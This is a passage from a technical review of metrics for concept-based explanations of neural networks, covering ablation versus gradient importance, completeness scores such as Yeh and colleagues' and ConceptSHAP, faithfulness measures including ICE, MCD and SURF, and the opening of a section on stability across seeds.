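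Kumar and Ahuja replace deletion with a test of whether a simple formula can reproduce the network's outputs from the concepts. For researchers who still use deletion, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls, including edits that should have no effect, irrelevant edits of the same size, naturally occurring replacement values, and measurements of unintended effects. An edit that changes the output far more than irrelevant edits of the same size is reasonable evidence that the concept matters, though the exact size of the effect remains doubtful.

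### Predicting an answer and causing it

To change a language model's behaviour, researchers often look for latents whose activity correlates with that behaviour, then ablate or steer them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether this way of choosing latents works.

Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method called FDFI ranked the latents by how strongly their activity was related to the answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

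They also prove that the problem is general. A latent can predict an answer perfectly without affecting it, like the fence that appeared in every snowy photograph. If an edit moves the activation in a direction in which natural activations don't vary, we can't determine its effect by observing activations and outputs. This limit applies to correlations and every other score based only on observation.

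Researchers can compute the gradient directly in an actual network. Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates with predictions from linear regression on the latents' activity, across four language models and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For latents selected by FDFI, the gradient estimate was typically 3% to 5% as large as the regression slope. Slightly steering latents chosen for their large regression slopes produced effects that matched the gradient almost exactly.

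When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was one. Regression was right in only 17% to 35%. Its score could fall below the 50% expected from guessing a direction at random because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The regression often predicted no change because it used only the last token, and many of the latents were active only on earlier ones. This explains part of the gap, although versions that averaged over all the tokens still overstated the effects.

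The gradient was also better for choosing latents. Guo and colleagues used each score to select up to ten latents per task, then ablated the set on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or regression for every model and task, and larger effects on average than FDFI's sets in three of the four models. But gradients describe small changes, and when the researchers steered with five times a latent's maximum natural activity, the estimate was off by more than half for most latents. A sensible procedure is to use observation to find candidates, gradients to narrow them down, and real interventions of the intended size to check the few that remain.

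Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the network normally uses the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample that can be reproduced with two numbers. The first is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on the output. The second strongly affects the output but is always 0 in natural activations. A researcher takes an activation with the concept, (1, 0), and one without it, (0, 0), and copies the part that lies along the direction (1, 1) from the first to the second. The result is (0.5, 0.5). The output changes only because the edit made the second number nonzero, which never happens when the network processes real text. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the concept normally affects the output through this direction.

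## Completeness: how much of the prediction the concept set recovers

Completeness measures how much of the model's prediction one can recover from the scores of the whole concept set. Importance scores and deletion tests compare the concepts that a method has found, so they can't show what it has missed. Suppose a logit is the sum of equal contributions from 100 concepts, and a method finds ten of them. Each of the ten gets a TCAV score of 1, and removing any of them lowers the logit, yet 90% of the logit remains unexplained.

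### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues reason that if a concept set captures everything the model uses, the concept scores should be enough to work out the prediction. They test this by turning the scores back into an activation and running the rest of the network on it. As before, h is the first part of the network and g is the second. Let v(x) be the concept scores for input x, and let r be a learned map from scores to activations (the paper's own letter for this map is g). The completeness score is

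η = (maxᵣ acc[g(r(v(x)))] − c) / (acc[g(h(x))] − c).

Here acc is the share of inputs that get the correct label, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means the concept scores predict the label no better than guessing, and 1 means they predict it as well as the original activations.

Estimating the score takes five steps:

1. Cut the network at a layer and divide the activation into parts that correspond to regions of the input. The fifth convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-16, for example, produces a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. This gives 49 parts, each covering a 164 × 164 square of a 224 × 224 image.
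2. Scale each part's activation to length 1 and take its dot product with every concept vector. Replace values below a threshold with zero, because a weak match means only that the concept is absent. Then scale the list of scores to length 1.
3. Join the lists. With 49 parts and 50 concepts, there are 2,450 scores per image.
4. Train r to turn the scores into an activation. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units and adjust its weights to make the correct label as probable as possible, while g stays fixed.
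5. Measure the accuracy on validation data and put it into the formula.

Yeh and colleagues keep g, although training a new classifier directly on the scores would be simpler, because the result then depends on the model they want to explain and because training r takes much less computation than retraining everything after the cut. Together, r and g form a surrogate, a function that turns concept scores into a prediction. Training may not find the best possible r, in which case the completeness estimate is too low. But a flexible r may perform computations that the model itself doesn't.

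### One missing concept

Yeh and colleagues use the exclusive or (XOR) to show why one has to test concepts as a set. The XOR of several yes-or-no concepts is 1 if an odd number of them are present. Suppose a model outputs the XOR of three concepts, each present half the time and independent of the others:

| First concept | Second concept | Output if the third is absent | Output if the third is present |
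|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so predictions from the first two concepts are right 50% of the time, and the completeness is (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0. Adding the third concept raises it to 1. However many concepts there are, completeness stays at 0 until the last one is added. A low score can therefore mean that the concepts are irrelevant or that a single one is missing.

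TCAV can miss these concepts too, since each one raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others.

Completeness also depends on which output is being recovered. In the toy classifier, whose wolf logit is 3·snow + 1·ears − 2, snow alone is complete for the decision, because the answer is "wolf" exactly when there is snow. It isn't complete for the logit, which also depends on the ears. With snow, the logit is 1 or 2, so the best guess is 1.5. Without snow, it is −2 or −1, so the best guess is −1.5. Each guess is off by 0.5, and snow accounts for 90% of the logit's variance. Adding ears recovers the rest, and the fence contributes nothing to either output.

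### Film reviews and animals

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. Their method trains the concept vectors and r together to predict the correct labels. Two further terms in the objective pull each concept vector towards its nearest patches or passages and push the vectors apart, which should make the concepts more coherent and distinct.

On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The network was right about 90% of the time, and guessing gives 50%, so the surrogate's accuracy must have been about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 88.8%. Losing only about one percentage point with four concepts is impressive, but the surrogate gets four scores for every ten-word passage rather than four for the whole review, so it has much more information than "four concepts" suggests.

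For images, the researchers used an Inception-V3 network that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. The method learned 70 concept vectors, of which they dropped 17 as near-duplicates. One remaining concept was grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Completeness stayed above 0.9 when they varied the weights of the two coherence terms between 2 and 20. Since random guessing would be right 2% of the time, this means that predictions from the concepts were at least 81% accurate.

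They compared their method with PCA, k-means and ACE for different numbers of concepts, and theirs had the highest completeness. They published the comparison as a graph, without exact values. The result isn't surprising, because the other methods don't train their concepts to predict labels. Their comparison with a version of their own method that left out the completeness objective is more informative. That version's completeness was much lower, so one can't assume that concepts trained only to be coherent and distinct will also be complete.

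Yeh and colleagues suggest in their 2022 review that people who choose concepts by hand should add more concepts if completeness is low. If completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

### Dividing the score among the concepts

A completeness score belongs to the whole set, so it doesn't show how much each concept contributes. ConceptSHAP divides it up using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who cooperate. For a set C of m concepts, the importance of concept i is

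sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of concepts from C that excludes i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. In other words, add the concepts one at a time in every possible order, note how much completeness rises when concept i joins, and average the results. Yeh and colleagues note that this is the only way of assigning importance that satisfies four axioms:

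- Efficiency: the values add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every set of other concepts get the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if one combines two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the importance values combine in the same way.

Because ConceptSHAP is additive, one can calculate a concept's value for each class and average these values, weighted by class size, to get its overall value.

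The Shapley value handles XOR sensibly, but it also hides an important difference. Compare a model that computes the XOR of two concepts with one that depends on a single concept, which the discovery method has returned twice:

| Concepts available | Completeness, XOR | Completeness, duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two concepts, both weights in the formula are ½. For XOR, the first concept adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½. With duplicates, the first concept adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which also gives ½. By symmetry, the second concept gets ½ in both cases. Yet removing one duplicate leaves completeness at 1, while removing one XOR concept reduces it to 0. Anyone who uses ConceptSHAP to decide which concepts to keep should also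 check the completeness of the set without each concept, which takes only m extra measurements.

The exact calculation requires the completeness of every subset of concepts. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but the 53 animal concepts have about nine quadrillion, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression. On film reviews, the values of the four concepts add up to 0.901, but efficiency requires a total of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may be due to estimation error.

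*CEBaB* compared the effects estimated by an adapted version of ConceptSHAP with measured effects. People had rewritten restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the food, and leave the rest alone, so the researchers could measure how much each change moved a classifier's output. A simple baseline estimated the effect by finding another review with the desired combination of aspects and comparing the outputs. ConceptSHAP wasn't the best method on any of the three error measures, and the baseline was the best overall. However, ConceptSHAP was at a disadvantage because the baseline had information about the intended change and ConceptSHAP didn't. ConceptSHAP was also designed to divide up accuracy over a dataset rather than to predict the effect of a single edit.

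### The same name for a different score

Graph neural networks classify graphs, such as molecules, or the individual nodes in them. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) clusters the node activations in such a network with k-means and treats each cluster as a concept. It adapts Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, using the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts the correct label from the cluster. Unlike the original, this score doesn't use the second part of the network, subtract the accuracy of guessing, or divide by the network's accuracy.

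| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Reported completeness |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| BA-Community | 0.990 | 0.678 |
| BA-Grid | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.955 | 0.949 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.869 | 0.713 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.899 | 0.967 |

The first five datasets are artificial graphs, and the last two are real molecules and Reddit discussions. The seven scores average 0.891, although the paper's abstract gives 0.753.

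These figures aren't comparable with Yeh and colleagues' scores, which correct for guessing. Magister and colleagues take the Mutagenicity result to mean that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset, but guessing between the two classes already gets 50%. Yeh and colleagues' formula would give (0.713 − 0.5)/(0.869 − 0.5) = 0.58 for Mutagenicity and 0.64 for BA-Community, which has eight classes.

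The completeness score also depends on the number of concepts. On BA-Shapes, the reported score rose from 0.810 with five clusters to 0.964 with ten, then fell to 0.956 with fifteen. Magister and colleagues reasonably use the score to choose the number of clusters, but comparing the scores of a method that returns five concepts and one that returns ten would be unfair.

Another measure called completeness applies to models that predict from labelled concepts and an unlabelled channel. It estimates how much information the channel holds beyond the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) points out that this score can be 1 even if nobody can tell how the channel uses the concepts.

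### Correct labels or the model's own answers

In four of the seven graph datasets, the decision tree was more accurate than the network it was supposed to explain. Two of the differences are under one percentage point and may be noise, but on REDDIT-BINARY the tree was 96.7% accurate and the network 89.9%. For that dataset, Yeh and colleagues' formula would give a completeness score of 1.17. A concept set can't recover more than 100% of a model's predictions, so the score must be measuring something else.

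Both accuracies are measured against the correct labels, so completeness doesn't measure how often the surrogate and the model agree on the same inputs. The film-review network was wrong on about 10% of reviews and its surrogate on about 11.2%. The two would disagree on 1.2% of reviews if the surrogate repeated all of the network's mistakes, and on 21.2% if their mistakes never overlapped, but completeness would be 0.97 in both cases. The actual disagreement is probably closer to 1.2%, because the surrogate uses the network's own activations and second part.

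The toy classifier shows how this can mislead. Suppose half of the photographs show wolves. Snow appears in 80% of the wolf photographs and 20% of the others, while pointed ears appear in 90% and 10%. Within each group, snow and ears are independent. The classifier predicts "wolf" when there is snow, so it is right 80% of the time, and snow alone has a completeness of 1. But r can also map the ears score to the input where g normally takes the snow score. The surrogate then predicts "wolf" when there are ears and is right 90% of the time, so the completeness of ears is (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1.33. Ears seem to explain the classifier better than snow, although they never change its prediction.

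Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* that completeness should not depend on the correct labels. If we want to know how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decision, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid the loan. They therefore replace each label with the model's prediction. In the toy example, ears match the classifier's prediction in 74% of photographs, so their completeness becomes (0.74 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.48, while snow's stays at 1.

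This puts the two concepts in the right order, and many people already assume the score measures it. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023), for example, describes Yeh and colleagues' score as consistency with the original model. But ears still get nearly half of the maximum because they often occur with snow. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge in their review that even scores along a random direction contain some predictive information.

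### Counting instead of training

Using the model's answers as labels also simplifies the calculation. Take one yes-or-no concept c and a model f that answers yes or no, and write yes as +1 and no as −1. Feng and colleagues prove that the best accuracy attainable from the concept is

½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ),

where the sum covers ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1. The proof is short. For each value of the concept, the best surrogate gives whichever answer the model gives more often. When there are ears, the classifier says "wolf" 74% of the time, so its average answer is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Without ears, the average is −0.48. The formula gives ½ + ½ · 0.48 = 0.74, as before. Nobody needs to train r, because counting the model's answers is enough.

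Feng and colleagues derive their measures from three axioms. A measure should add up contributions from individual examples, stay the same if an example is split into two identical ones that share its probability, and be high when the concept and the model's answer match. They interpret completeness as sufficiency, meaning how reliably the answer follows from the concept. For a model that detects members of the cat family, the concept "Persian cat" is sufficient but not necessary. They link TCAV to necessity, but prove this only for the last layer, under the strong assumption that all the activations in a class point in almost the same direction.

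The theorem covers one concept at a time, so it gives each part of an XOR a completeness of 0. The theorem also shows a weakness in how the score corrects for guessing. If a model answers "wolf" for 90% of photographs, a surrogate that always answers "wolf" agrees with it 90% of the time, even if the surrogate's only concept is irrelevant. If we subtract 0.5 for random guessing, that concept gets (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Subtracting 0.9, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, would correctly reduce the score to 0.

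### Recovering the output itself

Agreement on answers still ignores how confident the model was. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, therefore compare the outputs themselves. Their model completeness error is

MCE = min_q √E[‖f(x) − q(v(x))‖²],

where q can be any function of the concept scores. For the logit of the original toy classifier, with snow and ears independent, the error is 0.5 for snow alone and 0 for snow and ears together.

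They prove that this error is at most L times the reconstruction error, where L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two activations. If the concepts rebuild the activations well and L is small, the concept set must be nearly complete. Yeh and colleagues had been more cautious about this connection. They proved that PCA maximises a version of completeness, but only under conditions they called extremely stringent, because the later layers can turn a small reconstruction error into a large change in the output.

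The guarantee works in only one direction, since a large reconstruction error may cause little or no completeness error. Suppose a concept set leaves out one of the toy example's three concepts, and r fills in its average value of 0.5. The reconstruction error is 0.5 whichever concept is missing, and L is √10, so the completeness error can be at most 1.58. The actual completeness error is 1.5 without snow, 0.5 without ears and 0 without the fence.

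Kůr and colleagues found a similar gap in a ResNet-50. They used PCA, NMF, k-means and two kinds of autoencoder to find between 5 and 50 concepts. In the penultimate layer, the error in the outputs was about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. The logit of the predicted class was still off by about 6, which is large in absolute terms but understandable with at most 50 concepts for 1,000 classes. Training a better map from the concept scores to the outputs reduced the overall error by at most about 9%, so most of the error seems to come from information missing from the concept scores rather than from a poor map.

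For explaining a model, its own outputs are a better target than the correct labels, but whether to use its answers or its logits depends on the purpose. Logits can be too strict, because adding the same number to every class's logit counts as an error even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Snow alone can be a complete explanation for someone who only wants to know why the model called a photograph a wolf, but someone who wants to know how close the decision was also needs the ears.

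## Faithfulness: does a complete concept set explain the model?

A concept set can be complete even if nobody could work out the model's prediction from the explanation. Take the toy classifier, whose wolf logit is 3·snow + 1·ears − 2, and suppose a discovery method returns two mixtures instead of snow and ears:

- first concept = 0.6·snow + 0.8·ears
- second concept = 0.8·snow − 0.6·ears

The set is complete, because 0.6 times the first score plus 0.8 times the second gives snow, and a similar sum gives ears. But an explanation that uses this set can still give the concepts the wrong importance, such as 1 each. In a photograph with snow and ears, the scores are 1.4 and 0.2. A reader who adds them and subtracts 2 gets −0.4 and expects "not wolf", but the real logit is 2, which is the result with the correct weights of 2.6 and 1.8.

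Completeness measures whether the concept scores contain the information needed for the prediction, while faithfulness measures how closely the explanation shown to people, including its weights, reproduces the model's output.

*UFO* (2023) distinguishes three grades of faithfulness. The strictest requires the explanation to match all of the model's outputs for every possible image, the next requires this only for a chosen set of images, and the weakest requires the explanation to match only the predicted class. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) instead defines faithfulness as the change in the output after perturbing a concept, which is closer to what earlier sections called importance.

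### Rebuilding the activation

Measuring faithfulness also requires a surrogate, and researchers have built it in different ways. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced a method called ICE, which usually finds concepts by NMF. Its surrogate multiplies the concept scores by the concept vectors to rebuild the activation, then runs the rest of the network. If u holds the scores and e is the part of the activation that the concepts fail to rebuild, the logit in the last layer is

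logit = uVᵀw + e·w + b,

where w is the class's weight vector and b is a constant. The explanation omits e·w, so that term is its error.

Zhang and colleagues compare the surrogate with the network in two ways: how often they choose the same class, and how far apart their logits for the correct class are, relative to the network's logit. They tested networks that classify everyday objects and birds, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA matched the networks best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. More concepts improved the match. They also suggest replacing the network with the surrogate where exact explanations matter, because the explanation then describes the classifier without error. With 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA, this lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%.

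A network can choose the same class from rebuilt activations as from the original ones but assign very different probabilities. Bhusal and colleagues rebuilt activations with ICE, CRAFT and their own method, FACE, and compared the resulting probabilities with the originals using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On ImageNet photographs, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error (0.296, against 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE) but the highest KL divergence (0.359, against 0.240 and 0.220). For English springer spaniels, all three methods preserved the network's answers, but ICE and CRAFT changed the probabilities considerably.

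The map that Yeh and colleagues train also rebuilds an activation, but it can combine the scores in any way that helps to recover the correct label. ICE is much more constrained because it must use the concept vectors it found.

### A guarantee that comes from the remainder

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* guarantees that its explanations add up to the model's logit. Besides the concepts, which are subspaces, it uses one more subspace, the residual, which contains every direction at right angles to all of the concepts. Any activation then splits into one part per concept and a residual part. Since the last layer is linear, the logit splits the same way:

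logit = b + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ + r_residual.

Here each r is the dot product of one part with w. The equation always holds, even for subspaces chosen at random, because the residual absorbs whatever they miss. It therefore provides no evidence that the concepts are good. In the paper's example of a police van, the residual mainly covered the background and was the only part that lowered the logit, so a reader who ignored it would overestimate the network's confidence.

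MCD's completeness score is more informative. It measures how much of the weight vector lies outside the residual:

η = 1 − ‖w_residual‖² / ‖w‖².

In the toy classifier, w is (3, 1, 0), so snow alone scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, η requires neither labels nor training, but it does not account for how activations vary. If every photograph contained ears, snow alone would explain all the differences between logits, yet η would still be 0.9.

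For ten image classes in a ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach η = 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7. These counts exaggerate MCD's conciseness, because its concepts had 44.2 dimensions on average and together used roughly 212 directions, more than PCA did. They still captured far more than chance, since 212 random directions in this 2,048-dimensional space would give an η of about 0.10.

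### Loss recovered

Researchers who study language models often put a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into the model and measure the damage. The usual measure of damage is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the word-piece that actually comes next. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original).

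L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

This score can be misleadingly high because zeroing a whole layer's activation can damage the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is 3 originally, 11 with zeros and 3.4 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss, even though the model typically gives the correct word-piece about a third less probability. If the baseline were a less destructive replacement with a loss of 7, the same autoencoder would score 90%.

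This matters less when two autoencoders share a baseline. O'Neill and colleagues compared autoencoders by loss recovered and found that those trained on medical text scored higher on such text than general-purpose ones. Kumar and Ahuja accept output losses for comparing autoencoders, but argue that these losses don't show whether any one autoencoder is good enough. Like completeness, loss recovered is calculated using the correct answer rather than the model's own.

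### Three requirements for a surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja argue that existing measures make explanations look more faithful than they are. They start from the definition that an explanation is completely faithful if a surrogate can use it to reproduce the model's output for every input. They then add three requirements:

1. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning that a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that takes a neural network, the explanation has only moved the difficulty elsewhere.
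2. The surrogate should use every part of the explanation, including the importance weights. Otherwise, wrong weights would not affect the score.
3. The measure should count errors on all classes, because an explanation can get the predicted class right and misrepresent the rest of the output.

They conclude that the measures of Zhang and colleagues and of Yeh and colleagues fail all three. Both measures rebuild the activation, omit the importance weights, and cover only the predicted or correct class.

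Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), is a weighted sum. For class i, it predicts the logit

ŷᵢ = bᵢ + Σₖ αᵢₖuᵢₖ,

where uᵢₖ is the score of concept k in the set for class i, αᵢₖ is its importance, and bᵢ is the network's own constant. There is nothing to train, and a concept that is needed only to rebuild the activation can be left out without a penalty.

They measure the error in two ways. The logit error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all images and classes, where yᵢ is the real logit. The probability error is

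½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

averaged over images, where p and p̂ are the probabilities from the model and the surrogate. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja use both because logits have no fixed scale and dilute the predicted class among all the others, while probabilities mostly reflect the predicted class.

### A sanity check with random concepts

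Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The last layer computes each class's logit from one weight vector, so they made a perfect explanation by treating the vector's direction as the class's only concept and its length as the importance. They then replaced the importance weights with random numbers, and then the concepts too. A good measure should give worse scores as the explanation becomes more random.

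Each cell gives the surrogate's agreement with the network's top answer, followed by the probability error:

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random weights | Random concepts and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE's reconstruction | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| Learned map, trained on probabilities | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
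| Learned map, trained on logits | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 |

Only SURF's scores get steadily worse. The learned map did badly with a perfect explanation and very well with a meaningless one. Agreement on the top answer is also a weak test, because for SURF with random weights it stayed at 97.5% while most of the probability went to the wrong classes.

SURF had an advantage, however, because it uses the same formula as the network's last layer, so its perfect score follows from the definition of a perfect explanation. ICE's only failure is that it doesn't respond to random weights. That would be a serious flaw in a method that calculates its weights separately, but ICE derives them from the concept vectors and the network's last layer, so they can't go wrong independently of those.

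### Why random concepts can keep the information

The two mixtures of snow and ears mean nothing to a person, but together they determine both features. The same is true of random directions. If activations vary in only k dimensions, k random scores almost always determine them exactly. A well-trained classifier's activations may nearly meet this condition, because those for the same class tend to gather around a common centre, and 101 centres always fit in a 100-dimensional space. A flexible decoder could therefore often use 101 random scores to identify the centre nearest an activation.

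This explanation requires a decoder that can combine the scores. But in the formula given in Kumar and Ahuja's supplement, the map computes each class's logit from that class's score alone. One random score contains much less information than all of them together, so the map's 97.6% agreement with the network remains puzzling.

The check also omits a step of the original completeness score. Yeh and colleagues set weak scores to zero, but Kumar and Ahuja keep them. This layer has 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between an activation and a random direction is typically only about 0.02, and a threshold could remove most of the information in the random directions' scores. A simple safeguard would be to report completeness for both the discovered concepts and an equal number of random directions.

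### A fault of the definition or of its training?

Yeh and colleagues define completeness by the best possible map, which training may not find. For the perfect explanation, we can check whether a better one exists. Let wᵢ be the weight vector of class i. The class's concept score is uᵢ = a·wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖, and the correct logit, apart from the constant, is ‖wᵢ‖uᵢ. Now look for a single vector z such that

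wᵢ·z = ‖wᵢ‖ for every class i.

This gives 101 equations with 2,048 unknowns, which have a solution if the weight vectors are linearly independent. The map r(u) = uz then produces exactly the right logit for every class. A network with 500 hidden units can compute this map because it needs only two ReLU units, one for positive scores and one for negative scores.

The best possible map therefore gives 100% agreement, so the 9.0% reflects a failure of training. The version trained on logits also suggests a training failure, because it scored the same 6.1% whatever explanation it received. One possible cause is the learning rate, which started at 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for the training algorithm.

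Better training couldn't lower the 97.6% result for random concepts, however, because the best possible map must do at least as well as the trained one. That is acceptable if completeness is only meant to measure information, but it means the score can't measure whether an explanation, as shown, accounts for the prediction. Anyone who uses a learned map should first check that it gives a high score to an explanation known to be perfect.

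### How faithful are existing methods?

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. The sparse autoencoder used one dictionary of 505 latents for all classes.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Agreement on top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
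| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

ICE's two results are compatible because a surrogate can choose the same class as the network but give it a very different probability. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.90 and the surrogate gives it 0.27, spreading the rest thinly over the other 100 classes, they agree on the answer but the probability error is 0.63. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did hardly any better than the random explanation in the sanity check, which had an error of 0.883. Giving every class the same probability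 would probably produce a similar error.

MCD's logits would have been exactly right if the residual had been included. Kumar and Ahuja set the residual to zero because nobody can interpret it, which is a fair way to treat MCD. The resulting error of 2.60 measures how much the visible concepts leave out.

They give two reasons for the poor results. First, most methods find a separate set of concepts for each class, using only images of that class. To predict the zebra logit for a photograph of a ship, SURF therefore has to reconstruct the ship from zebra concepts, which it does badly. Second, most methods don't try to reproduce the logits.

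The first reason raises a question about the requirement to count all classes. The requirement is reasonable for an explanation of the whole classifier, or of why the network chose "zebra" over "horse". But it is too strict for an explanation of one class on its own images, because a method that explains why the network recognises zebras is not meant to predict the zebra logit for an image of a ship.

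The units also don match: SURF treats importance weights as coefficients in a sum, but CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance. For the toy photograph with snow and ears, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, so SURF predicts a logit of 0.9 + 0.1 − 2 = −1 instead of 2, even though the concepts are exactly right. CRAFT usually ranked the right class first, but its probability error was close to that of an even guess, as expected if its logits were too small.

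The same problem probably explains CRAFT's low score on photographs of faces. For a network that detects attributes such as hats, CRAFT's surrogate matched the network's decisions only 19.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Neither its concept scores nor its Sobol indices can be negative, so each concept can only push the surrogate towards "present", and most attributes are absent from most faces. Kumar and Ahuja are right that a reader can't calculate the output from such numbers, but CRAFT's low score may reflect its importance weights more than its concepts.

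The ranking of methods also varied across networks. On VGG11, an older image classifier, the sparse autoencoder still had the lowest probability error (0.567), but it agreed with the network on only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. On the face attributes, MCD had 96.6% agreement, compared with 81.9% for the autoencoder. On a network that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, a substantial error for an explanation, though smaller than the network's own average error of 5.14 years.

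SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network is already a weighted sum. In earlier layers, a weighted sum generally can't reproduce the output, so SURF would need a different formula for most sparse autoencoders in language models. Even at the last layer, an explanation with a perfect score wouldn't show how the network gets from pixels to concepts. An extreme case is the perfect explanation in the sanity check, which is that the network answers "zebra" because the activation points in the zebra direction. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a test of whether people understand the concepts.

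### Faithfulness and the number of concepts

A longer list of concepts can describe more of the model, but people can keep only a few items in mind. Kumar and Ahuja point out that researchers have usually chosen the number of concepts arbitrarily, using 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT, for example. They suggest plotting SURF's errors against the number of concepts and stopping where the curve levels off.

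For CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, adding concepts helped little or increased at least one of the errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found that ICE matched its network better as they added concepts. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues' logit measure covers only the correct class. More zebra concepts can help rebuild zebras without making the zebra logit for a ship more accurate.

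Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both levelled off. But each new concept in these methods is a subspace that can add dozens of directions, so the number of concepts understates how complex the explanation is.

Grobrügge and colleagues concluded from deletion and insertion tests that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. SURF's evidence supports this only when both methods had few concepts; MCD was more faithful when they had many. People also found HU-MCD's concepts much easier to tell apart, so it is the better choice for showing five concepts.

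## Stability: do the same concepts return with another seed or dataset?

Two concept sets can both reproduce a network's outputs well and still have few concepts in common. To test stability, researchers repeat the search with one thing changed:

- the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights and sometimes the order of its training data
- the sample of data, drawn again from the same source
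- the dataset itself, replaced by one with a different mix of content

### Matching two concept sets

Discovery methods return concepts in no particular order, so the first concept from one run may correspond to the 412th from another. Researchers therefore have to match the two sets before comparing them:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every concept vector from the first run and every concept vector from the second.
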